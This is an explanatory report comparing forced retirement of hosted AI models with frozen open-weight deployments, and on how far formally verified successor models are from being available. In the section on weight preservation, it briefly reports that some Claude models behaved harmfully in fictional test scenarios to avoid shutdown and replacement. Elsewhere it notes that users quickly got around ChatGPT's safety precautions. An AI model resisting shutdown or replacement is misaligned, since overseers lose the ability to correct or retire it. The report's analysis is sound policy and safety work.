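# Forced retirement of hosted AI models versus frozen open-weight deployments: which makes later replacement by verified models easier?

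## What are hosted and self-hosted models, and what would a verified successor be?

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. An organisation can use one in two ways. It can rent a hosted model, which a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs on its own machines and offers over the internet. Or it can use a self-hosted model by downloading an open-weight model, which the developer lets anyone copy, and running it on machines the organisation owns or controls. Providers shut down old versions of their hosted models on their own schedules, but nobody outside the organisation can shut down a self-hosted model.

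### One office task, run twice

Suppose an insurer uses software to answer customers' questions from its policy documents, and a customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The software searches the documents for the few passages that look most relevant, then combines them with her question and some standing instructions to form the prompt. These instructions might be to answer only from the passages and to refer the customer to an employee if the passages don't answer her question.

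With a hosted model, the software sends the prompt to the provider's API, an interface that lets one company's program make requests of another's. The request names the model, often as a snapshot, meaning a fixed, dated version. The provider's machines generate a reply and send it back, and the insurer typically pays by the amount of text sent and received.

Those machines run the model's weights, a file of usually billions of numbers that training has adjusted until arithmetic on them turns a prompt into a sensible reply. Whoever holds the file can run the model, and here only the provider holds it. The insurer is only allowed to send requests. When the provider retires the snapshot, those requests fail or go to a different model, and the insurer has to migrate, which means adapting its prompt, code and tests to another model, whether or not it had planned to.

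The insurer can do the same task with downloaded weights. It copies the file onto a server with suitable chips and points its software at that server instead of the provider's. The document store and the customer's question about a burst pipe stay the same, and much of the prompt may too. The insurer can also fine-tune the model by training the weights a little further on its own past correspondence, and keep the altered file. This freedom also carries a risk. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that nothing inherent in an open-weight model stops a user from overriding its safety mechanisms. If the insurer then leaves the file unchanged for years, it has a frozen deployment, which will keep working even if the developer takes down the download page or goes out of business.

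Either way, the insurer has built a model that nobody has proved safe into its daily work. Developers test their models, sometimes at length, but testing can only find the failures that testers look for. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its public release.

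Stronger guarantees may become available and affordable some years from now. By then, many institutions will be using models like the insurer's, with staff and procedures arranged around them. "Substitution" will mean replacing such a model with one that carries a guarantee, and the question is which of the two arrangements makes this easier. Forced retirement at least gives customers practice in changing models, though the provider decides what comes next. A frozen deployment leaves the choice and timing to the user, who may never replace the model. Providers publish their shutdown dates, but nobody keeps a register of what runs on private servers, so outsiders know much more about hosted models than self-hosted ones.

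### What "verified" would have to mean

People use "verified" loosely, for anything from a passed audit to a theorem. Dalrymple and colleagues give it a usable definition. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. At best, the certificate is a proof covering every possible input. A weaker certificate gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and a still weaker one gives an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

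The world model is the least familiar part. Without it, one can verify only relations between the system's inputs and outputs, such as that a reply never contains a bank account number. But the insurer cares about outcomes. If the assistant tells the customer that her policy covers the pipe and she waits two days before calling a plumber, the harm is her flooded kitchen, which cannot be detected by checking the text alone.

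A calculation in the same paper shows how much the guarantee depends on the world model. If the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent, even though the proof is correct.

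Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications from 0, where there is none, to 7, where the specification encodes everything that humans might want in every context. Hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to express in a formal language fall around the middle. Engineers already write these routinely for automated controllers, for example to guarantee that a robot avoids collisions.

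The framework does not depend on how developers made the AI at the core. If the verifier can establish that the system's outputs meet the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the model's inner workings. A verified successor could therefore keep an old, opaque model and add a checked gate through which every output has to pass. We can define a verified successor as any replacement model or AI system that carries a machine-checked proof, or a quantified guarantee, of a stated safety property. The proof or guarantee covers only that property.

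### Proofs about the software around a model

How soon such a successor could arrive depends on what the proof has to cover. At the insurer, it might cover the ordinary software around the model, some narrow property of a neural network, or the behavior of the whole assistant. Progress on these three has been very uneven.

The insurer would like to know that its document search, which is ordinary software, never returns another customer's file. Computer scientists have had a method for proving such properties for decades. They write the requirement in a logical language and write a proof that the code meets it, then a proof checker, a small and well-understood program, checks every step. The difficulty was always the amount of labour. The standard example is seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may access). It took 20 person-years,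 according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports 8,700 lines of C code, about 165,000 lines of proof that the code does what its specification requires, and some 200,000 lines for the complete development.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired hackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But hardly anyone could afford such verification.

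Formal software verification became much easier in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports 180 million lines of proofs, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports a billion. People don't need to read proofs of either length, because a proof checker verifies them automatically.

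EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 entry points, small test programs that feed data into the libraries, exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. The proofs hold for inputs under 64 megabytes and within a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. A library that decodes an image into the wrong picture without crashing could still satisfy this property.

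Eight days later the security firm Zellic extended the approach to x86 processors, which are far more common. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof covering the behaviour of a Linux process running one compiled program from beginning to end. AI models again worked under expert guidance.

Donaldson and colleagues in London and Lausanne recently started a similar project, called Keystone, for the software that runs language models. It aims to produce a verified inference server, the program that takes in prompts from many users and computes replies from the weights. This is an unusually good target for verification because the next piece of text is a mathematical function of the weights and the text so far. The proof would show that a fast server still computes that function despite the many shortcuts it takes. One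 danger Donaldson has in mind is that a server could fail to keep users apart when their requests share a chip. A finished Keystone would be a real gain for the insurer, but it wouldn't address the main worry, which is that the weights themselves may produce bad advice.

### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers trying to prove something about the weights themselves have mostly asked a modest kind of question. If a network labels a photograph x₀ correctly, does it give the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small amount ε? In symbols, the claim is that for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, the network gives x the label it gives x₀. Testing images one by one can't settle this because there are far too many.

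Verification programs instead start from the range of allowed inputs and compute, layer by layer, upper and lower limits on each unit's output. If the lowest possible score for the right label still beats the highest possible score for every other label, the proof is complete. Often the limits are too loose to show this, so the program picks a unit, splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit is active and one where it is not, and computes tighter limits for each. It can keep splitting, but a network with 300 simple on-off units, the size of a well-known family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Good verifiers can avoid checking nearly all of them by computing tight limits, but not always.

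An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. In the introduction to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that "neural network verification remains an open problem". The largest network in the 2026 benchmarks was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). Its inclusion shows that the organisers set the tools questions about it, but not that the tools answered them. A tool that runs out of time on a question scores nothing for it.

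Language models use an architecture called the transformer, and the benchmark devoted to transformers uses much smaller networks. It has two image classifiers, each with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed it kept them small because transformers are so hard to verify. They classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the task is to check whether a label stays the same after a change of 1/255 in each pixel value. Another benchmark in the competition includes transformer parts in networks of up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary. The larger open-weight language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, thousands of times as many as the biggest network in the competition and millions of times as many as the two image classifiers.

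One benchmark comes closer to the insurer's situation. It uses two classifiers of about 4,000 parameters each, one trained on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and the other on medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence, along with reworded versions of it, into lists of numbers. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the same verdict everywhere in the smallest box containing all those lists. The benchmark paper suggests using such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, and an insurer could put one before its assistant to catch messages that a human ought to handle. The proof would cover only the classifier's behavior inside the box, not the language model that produces the numbers or a customer's question that falls outside the box.

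### Proofs about a whole general-purpose assistant

As of December 2026, no general-purpose model with a proof of safe behaviour is available, either hosted or for download. Lower prices would not change this, because verifiers cannot handle models of that size, and nobody has yet defined safe behaviour, in a form a verifier could use, for an assistant that may be asked any question.

Dalrymple and colleagues favour the approach but acknowledge that difficulty, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to identify a network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

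The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme in 2024 to build something of this kind. It aimed to show that powerful AI could do economically useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build agreement that such AI should run only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the strand for a general-purpose safeguarded AI workflow as cancelled. Ammann, who directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that the £18 million set aside for the cancelled strand had gone to tools for AI-assisted verification, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the applications would begin with cybersecurity.

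In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper and the programme's director at the time, attributed this to the rapid improvement of ordinary commercial models, not to a failure of the mathematics. He expected those models to have many of the needed abilities soon anyway, so paying a team to develop them had lost most of its value. Still, the programme's near-term products are now verified software and tools for making it, so it is unlikely to produce a verified assistant before it ends in late 2027.

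### Will automated proving close the gap?

The optimistic case starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so even an unreliable AI can be used to find them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if a language model makes things up when it writes a proof, because the checker will reject the result and the model will have to try again. Donaldson, who had largely given up on large-scale verification a decade earlier, dates the change to the models of late 2025 and now expects that projects that once took exceptional effort may soon be common.

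Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Mathematicians had been working on one since 2024 and expected it to take years. Claude finished in 11 days, largely on its own, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. If AI can now do work on that scale so quickly, the labour required is no longer a reason to think a verified AI system impractical.

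Ammann hopes that certificates can get around the difficulty of verifying large neural networks, at least for some uses. A certificate is a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but quick to check, and its existence implies that a system has the desired property. Engineers have long used one kind to show that a control system is stable. Researchers can now train a second neural network to find certificates that no human could write by hand. This method might provide a guarantee for a network that helps balance a power grid.

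However, treating customers properly has no agreed one-line specification like the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which every mathematician understands the same way. Donaldson stresses that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification. He also doubts that AI changes much for fully automatic verification, where the obstacle is the number of states a system can be in. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. They work for a firm that sells help with both, so one might discount their view a little. But Ammann, whose programme depends on proofs becoming easy to produce, also expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will still have to audit.

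Defenders of the framework have a better answer about the world model than about the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that nobody needs to predict what a customer will do, because the world model can include a range of possible behaviours and the verifier can require safety under each. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This seems right as an argument against relying on tests alone. It is weaker support for the claim that a verified assistant is coming, because the more things a customer might do with a reply, the fewer replies anyone can prove harmless.

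AI is removing the cost of proofs faster than the other obstacles to verification, but for a general-purpose assistant cost was never the only obstacle, and probably not the largest. The first verified successors that an insurer could buy will probably be systems with a narrow guarantee, such as a proof that the assistant cannot send customer records outside the company, whatever the model inside it produces. Security specialists already want this kind of guarantee. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth among the ten most important priorities. Its example of what to prevent is the unauthorised removal of data or weights.

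Even a narrow guarantee is useful only if a buyer who did not produce the proof has good reason to think it applies to the system they are using. Ammann lists this among the unsolved problems. For a self-hosted model, the check could be fairly simple, since the insurer holds the weights and can compare their fingerprint with the one in the proof. Fine-tuning would change the fingerprint, though, and a new release would need a new proof. A customer of a hosted model cannot see the weights, so it would have to take the provider's word or rely on cryptographic methods that, according to Ammann, still need much work before they suit systems of this size.

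## How do providers retire hosted models, and who can escape a shutdown?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, went through the usual stages of a hosted model's life in 14 months. Anthropic launched it on 29 September 2025. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic deprecated the model by publishing a shutdown date, recommending the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, and emailing customers who were using the old model through its API. They had 61 days to migrate before Anthropic retired the model on 30 November. Since then, according to the company's *Model deprecations*, requests for the model on Anthropic's own API return a 404 (not found) error. The undated name that some customers used pointed to the same snapshot, so it stopped working too.

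Amazon's cloud business, AWS, still runs the same model. It rents out Claude models through its Bedrock service and sets its own shutdown dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists Sonnet 4.5 as available until 8 April 2027. If the insurer had built its assistant on Sonnet 4.5, the shutdown deadline would have depended on which company it rented from.

### What the written policies promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three months for image generators and specialised variants, such as models adapted for writing code. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice, and OpenAI advises against using them for critical work unless the customer can migrate quickly. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons.

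In practice OpenAI has given both more and less notice than this. Kim (2026) compiled the official dates in *When the Model Retires* and found that OpenAI gave 91 days' notice for o1-preview and 234 for a preview of a GPT-4o voice model. But on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 and two snapshots of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, half the promised minimum for generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason for the difference in its list of deprecations.

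Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In the first half of 2025 it gave customers of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months, but for every shutdown it announced in 2026 it gave only 60 to 62 days. It also publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model, typically a year after launch. It launched Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and retired it exactly a year later, having given notice during that year. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date in October 2026, but Anthropic has not yet deprecated it.

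Microsoft rents out models from many developers through its Foundry service. When it launches a model, it sets a retirement date, normally 18 months later, so customers can know the deadline before they write any code. New customers can no longer adopt the model after 12 months, and Microsoft emails existing customers at least 60 days before retirement. Microsoft's schedule from June 2026 gives several newer OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, only 12 months from launch to retirement.

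AWS changed its retirement rules for models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026. Its *Model lifecycle* now sets a notice period of six months for most of these models and 45 days for the rest, and customers can look up which applies before they adopt a model. Models launched earlier should get at least a year on the service and at least six months' notice, but AWS has not always given that much notice. Customers of Claude 3 Haiku in the United States got the full six months, while those in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore got about five weeks.

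Once a notice period begins on Bedrock, new customers cannot adopt the model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. These rules make it hard to keep an old model as an occasional backup or to gain time by switching providers. AWS began the notice period for Sonnet 4.5 on 8 October 2026, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, so an Anthropic customer who wanted the extra four months on Bedrock had about a week to sign up.

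### How long a snapshot lasts

The table below gives the service lives of six snapshots, measured from the date in each name to the announced shutdown and rounded to the nearest month. The shutdown dates come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS, except that Microsoft's date for the older GPT-4o snapshot comes from its lifecycle policy.

| Snapshot | Date in its name | Shutdown by its developer | Shutdown by a cloud company |
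|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 (25 months) | Bedrock, US regions: 10 September 2026 (30 months) |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 (29 months) | Microsoft, standard deployments: 31 March 2026 (20 months) |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (26 months) | Microsoft: 1 October 2026 (22 months) |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 (21 months) | Microsoft: 14 October 2026 (18 months) |
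| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (16 months) | Microsoft: 6 February 2027 (18 months) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 (14 months) | Bedrock: 8 April 2027 (18 months) |

The newer models in the table have shorter lives, partly because of a selection effect. A model from late 2025 can only have a shutdown date by now if its provider is retiring it early. Providers also don't always retire models in order of age. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 about a month before the much older GPT-4o snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled an even older snapshot, GPT-4 from June 2023, to shut down on 23 October 2026, about 40 months after its release.

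Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, avoid the selection problem with a standard method from survival statistics that includes snapshots still running. Across 141 text-model snapshots from four developers, they estimate a median service life of 16 months. The medians are 18 months for OpenAI, 16 for Anthropic, 11 for Mistral and 10 for Google. The final deprecation notice typically arrives 11 months after release, so a customer who adopts a hosted model on its first day can expect a shutdown notice within about a year, and a later adopter has less time.

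### What happens on the day

At Anthropic and on Bedrock, requests to a retired model fail instead of going to the designated replacement. The insurer's assistant would therefore stop answering until somebody changed the model name in its software, and perhaps made other changes.

When Microsoft retires a model, it instead moves standard deployments to the replacement automatically, one region after another. It upgraded the May and August 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 this way at the end of March 2026. Microsoft had not previously offered GPT-5.1 as a standard regional deployment, and the upgrade brought the model to eight regions. Customers can normally test a replacement through a different type of deployment that uses machines around the world, starting about 90 days before the retirement. In its separate cloud for the US government, Microsoft moved the May 2024 snapshot to GPT-4.1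 rather than GPT-5.1.

Microsoft upgrades standard deployments to a new model automatically. Customers can turn this off, but their deployment then stops working on the retirement date. Customers who reserve capacity in advance get no automatic upgrade, so their service fails unless they start the move themselves. They can ask Microsoft to shift their traffic to the new model, which takes 20 to 30 minutes and doesn't interrupt service, or they can set up a second deployment, test it and switch over.

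Automatic upgrades matter for later replacement by verified models because they let a provider switch models without any action by the customer. If Microsoft chose a verified model as the replacement, it could reach even organisations that never read its emails. But the provider cannot check whether the insurer's prompt still produces sensible answers about burst pipes with the new model.

### Why fine-tuned versions go too

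The insurer may have paid to fine-tune a hosted model on its own correspondence, creating a version that nobody else uses. OpenAI shuts down such a version on the same date as its base model, the general model it was fine-tuned from.

Fine-tuning changes made to one model's weights don't work on a different model. The provider would have to keep running essentially the old model to keep the insurer's version available, so retiring only the base would free fewer machines.

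The customer can keep its training examples and fine-tune a newer model if the provider still offers fine-tuning. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-service fine-tuning in stages. From 6 January 2027, even active customers won't be able to start new training jobs, and eight days later OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o along with their fine-tuned versions. Customers who rely on those fine-tuned versions will have to get the same behaviour from a newer model by other means, such as longer instructions in the prompt.

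A provider can keep a fine-tuned version of a model running after retiring the base model. On Microsoft's Foundry, customers can use their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, a year after the base model's retirement. On Bedrock, customers can keep using an existing customised version during the notice period, but they cannot train a new one.

### Why providers retire models at all

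In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Even a rarely used model needs chips with its weights loaded in memory, and the provider could use those chips for a newer model with many more customers.

Old models also bring in little money compared with their successors. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. The typical model's share of revenue there had fallen to 2.5 per cent of its peak by the final deprecation notice, and to about 1 per cent by the shutdown. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, and the researchers expect businesses with tested, integrated systems to move more slowly. Banks and insurers may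 still depend on an old model when demand for it on such a marketplace has almost disappeared.

OpenAI presents retirement as part of launching "safer and more capable models". The newer models may well be safer, but routine shutdown dates follow the product calendar, whether or not anyone has found a fault in the old model.

Microsoft can retire a model on shortened notice if it finds a security or compliance problem, and OpenAI can do the same for safety concerns. If researchers discovered a dangerous flaw in a hosted model, its provider could withdraw it from all customers before the scheduled date, but nobody could do that with a self-hosted model.

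### Who gets more time

A few customers can keep using a model after its official shutdown. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through the standard API, but says that in some cases developers may be able to continue using it by paying for dedicated capacity, meaning machines reserved for them. They have to ask the sales team, and OpenAI publishes no price, time limit or list of eligible models. AWS says requests will fail after the shutdown date unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's developer.

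Nobody outside these companies knows how many such agreements exist. A government department or large bank that spends millions on a model is more likely to get one than a small firm, because reserved machines are expensive. It may also have more reason to want one, since it has more procedures to retest after a change.

Paid extended access on Bedrock is the last part of the notice period before the official shutdown date, so it gives customers no extra time. It lasts at least three months, during which the model's developer may raise the price. Higher prices give customers a reason to leave before the deadline. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list has a separate table for models at this stage. For Sonnet 4.5, the stage will run from 8 January to 8 April 2027. AWS's rules for models launched since September 2026 do not include it.

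Government customers sometimes get later dates. Microsoft is scheduled to keep GPT-4.1 in its US government cloud until 14 October 2027, a year longer than in its commercial cloud. Its policy is to match the two dates and extend the government one only if the replacement arrives late. One likely reason for the extra year is that GPT-4.1 was the government cloud's replacement for GPT-4o, which had a retirement date of 1 October 2026. On the commercial schedule, GPT-4.1 would have been retired less than two weeks after GPT-4o. AWS, by contrast, shut down Claude 3 Haiku on the same day in its government regions and its ordinary US regions.

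Providers also change shutdown dates for all customers. Kim records that Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Microsoft tells customers that it does not grant extensions on request, but it kept the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o for 22 months instead of the usual 18.

Claude Opus 3 is the clearest case of a provider keeping a retired model available. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but left it in its chat application for all paying subscribers and offers API access to people who apply. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says that many users and researchers find this model especially interesting and that it plans to approve applications liberally. But the company does not commit to doing the same for other models, and repeats that cost limits how many it can keep available.

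### GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT

Public pressure can also delay a shutdown. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*), then replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT users got no deprecation period: when an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and old conversations opened in the new one.

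Many users objected, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they preferred its warmer manner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model would return for subscribers. A few days later, OpenAI restored it to the model menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported.

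In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It argued that its newer models now offered much of what users had missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said business, enterprise and education customers could keep using the model until 3 April inside custom assistants they had built. Protests had delayed the model's removal for ordinary subscribers by about six months.

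Throughout this period, companies could still rent several dated snapshots of GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI had also offered the version then running in ChatGPT, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, but it removed this from the API in February 2026 after roughly three months' notice, according to VentureBeat. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of that later version, so customers who wanted it could only fall back on the November 2024 snapshot.

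The episode gives little reason to think an institution could save a model it depends on. GPT-4o had a large and vocal following, and OpenAI still removed it within a year of GPT-5's launch. Far fewer people would object if an insurer lost the obscure snapshot its claims software relies on, though the insurer might have a contract and a sales representative.

### Can a hosted model persist?

A hosted model can stay available after its official retirement, as Claude Opus 3 has, and a snapshot can remain in ordinary service for more than three years. But every extension needs the provider's agreement, and most published extensions have an end date. It is unclear how many governments and big companies have negotiated dedicated capacity. If many have, unverified models could last longest in the institutions where replacing them matters most.

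Even then, the provider would still decide when to retire the model, though a reserved machine makes it last longer. Unlike with a frozen open-weight model, the provider would know which customers still used the old model and could refuse to renew the arrangement once a verified successor became available.

Customers who rent an open-weight model can also escape a shutdown by moving the model to their own machines. AWS, for example, plans to remove more than two dozen models from Bedrock on 30 March 2027, including DeepSeek-R1 and several of Meta's Llama models. If a customer responds by running DeepSeek-R1 or Llama itself, the shutdown could turn a hosted model into a frozen deployment. Customers of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot do this, because they have never had the weights.

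Retirement doesn't necessarily destroy those weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It cited the loss to users and researchers, and the safety concern that some Claude models had behaved harmfully in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down and replaced. It also raised the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. Anthropic can therefore bring back an old model, and it hopes eventually to make past models public again. But the commitment doesn't give customers the right to demand an old model, and it doesn't provide them with a copy to run in the meantime.

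## What do organisations do when their model is shut off?

### Old models stay in use without a deadline

Organisations that face no shutdown date tend to keep the model they have. Datadog, whose software monitors other companies' computer systems, receives records of many customers' requests to language models. Its *State of AI Engineering* draws on such records from more than a thousand customers. In March 2026 the most common model in them was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier. About 22 per cent of the customers used it, roughly as many as used the much newer GPT-5.4.

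Datadog's customers were quick to try new models. Within a month of Claude Sonnet 4.6's release, 17 per cent of them were using it. But they added new models faster than they dropped old ones, and more than 70 per cent used at least three. These customers care more than most about running software well, so an average insurer may be even slower to remove old models.

OpenAI had not yet announced a shutdown of GPT-4o on its API, so this is a fair picture of how organisations behave without a deadline. In ChatGPT, by contrast, hardly anyone still chose GPT-4o when OpenAI announced its removal. The gap probably exists because people using ChatGPT got the new model unless they went looking for the old one, whereas a company's software keeps requesting the model named in its code until somebody edits that code.

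Some users also stay with an old model because it suits them. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the OpenRouter marketplace, describes groups of early users who remain with a model through many later releases. It attributes this to the model having been the first to do their particular job well enough at an acceptable price. Switching models on OpenRouter is so easy that the effort of editing code can't explain why they stay.

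Some customers have asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 available on the API past their announced shutdown date. On OpenAI's developer forum, a thread active in November 2026 is titled "Please Do Not Deprecate GPT-4.1 Until There Is a Genuine Behavioral Replacement". In another, a poster complains that the January shutdown comes "without required notice". Each thread had about 200 views.

### Most public projects migrate late

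The best evidence on what customers do when a model is retired comes from Kim, who searched GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Each change to a project is recorded as a commit, with a date and usually a short message explaining it. Kim looked for messages from 2024 to September 2026 that named a retired model or service next to words such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. A program matched 5,139 of these to a particular retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of the matched commits concerned models that the provider had already shut down.

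Keyword matching makes mistakes, so two people independently labelled a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed closely on most questions, and judged only 62 per cent of the sample to be real migrations. Many of the others updated a list of available models or mentioned the old name in passing. False matches were more common before the shutdown dates than after them, so Kim adjusted the results. This raised the estimated share of migrations made after the shutdown from 72 per cent to 82 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 79 to 84.

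The typical migration came 39 days after the model was shut off. Of the migrations made after the shutdown, only 9 per cent came within a week and 55 per cent within three months.

The share of applications that broke was probably lower than 82 per cent. Of the genuine late migrations, the two coders classed 40 per cent as repairs to software in use, 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14 per cent as tidying of model lists. Some projects were probably idle when their model disappeared, and others may have stopped using it in time and cleaned up the code later. Multiplying 82 per cent by 40 per cent suggests that about a third of all the migrations were late repairs of something that had failed. This rough estimate is a better guide to the damage than the 82 per cent.

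Some of the failures were hard to notice. In about 8 per cent of genuine migrations, the application had caught the provider's error message and returned something such as an apology or an empty result instead. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. With a fallback like this, the insurer's assistant might tell every customer that it could find nothing about burst pipes in their policy, and the insurer could take weeks to discover why.

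Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. The raw late share was 72 per cent for projects with no GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) and 74 per cent for those with at least 100. Experience also made little difference to how often projects were late. Kim found 85 projects that had gone through two or more retirements, and they were late 73 per cent of the time at both the first retirement and later ones. Their median delay, however, fell from 45 days to 22. Practice with forced retirements therefore seems to make developers quicker at repairs without making them plan ahead, though 85 projects are too few to rule out a modest improvement in planning.

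It is uncertain how far any of this applies to a bank or a ministry, because Kim could search only public code and most institutions keep theirs private. Institutions are also more likely to have an account manager at the provider and an employee whose job includes reading deprecation emails, but their approvals take longer. Kim's sample also leaves out nearly everyone who gave up, because an abandoned project produces no commit, and anyone who migrated without naming the old model in the commit message.

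### How much does notice help?

Kim found that longer notice went with fewer late migrations. Anthropic gave 60 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku, and 86 per cent of migrations came after the shutdown. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and 13 per cent were late. Kim fitted a statistical model to the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements in which the odds of migrating late are proportional to (days of notice)^−1.36, so doubling the notice would cut those odds by about 60 per cent.

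That estimate depends heavily on the Assistants API, which is a poor stand-in for a model. Developers who used it had to rewrite part of their software, as Kim points out, and a big job encourages people to start early. Among models alone, notice and lateness are much less closely related. A vision preview of GPT-4 and a preview of GPT-4 Turbo were both retired with about six months' notice, yet 97 per cent of migrations were late for one and 59 per cent for the other. Across the 13 retirements that Kim compared, the correlation between notice and lateness just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Longer notice probably helps, but six months was not enough for most of these projects to move in time.

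The shutdown itself had a more obvious effect. In the week after Anthropic shut down each of Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, there were 25 times as many migrations as in a typical week in the two months before. There was no such rush when Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash. Developers moved a steady 23 to 29 projects a week from February to July 2026. Google had listed an earliest possible retirement date from the start, then postponed the firm date by two months. Kim cannot tell whether developers took a movable deadline less seriously or Google switched the model off gradually.

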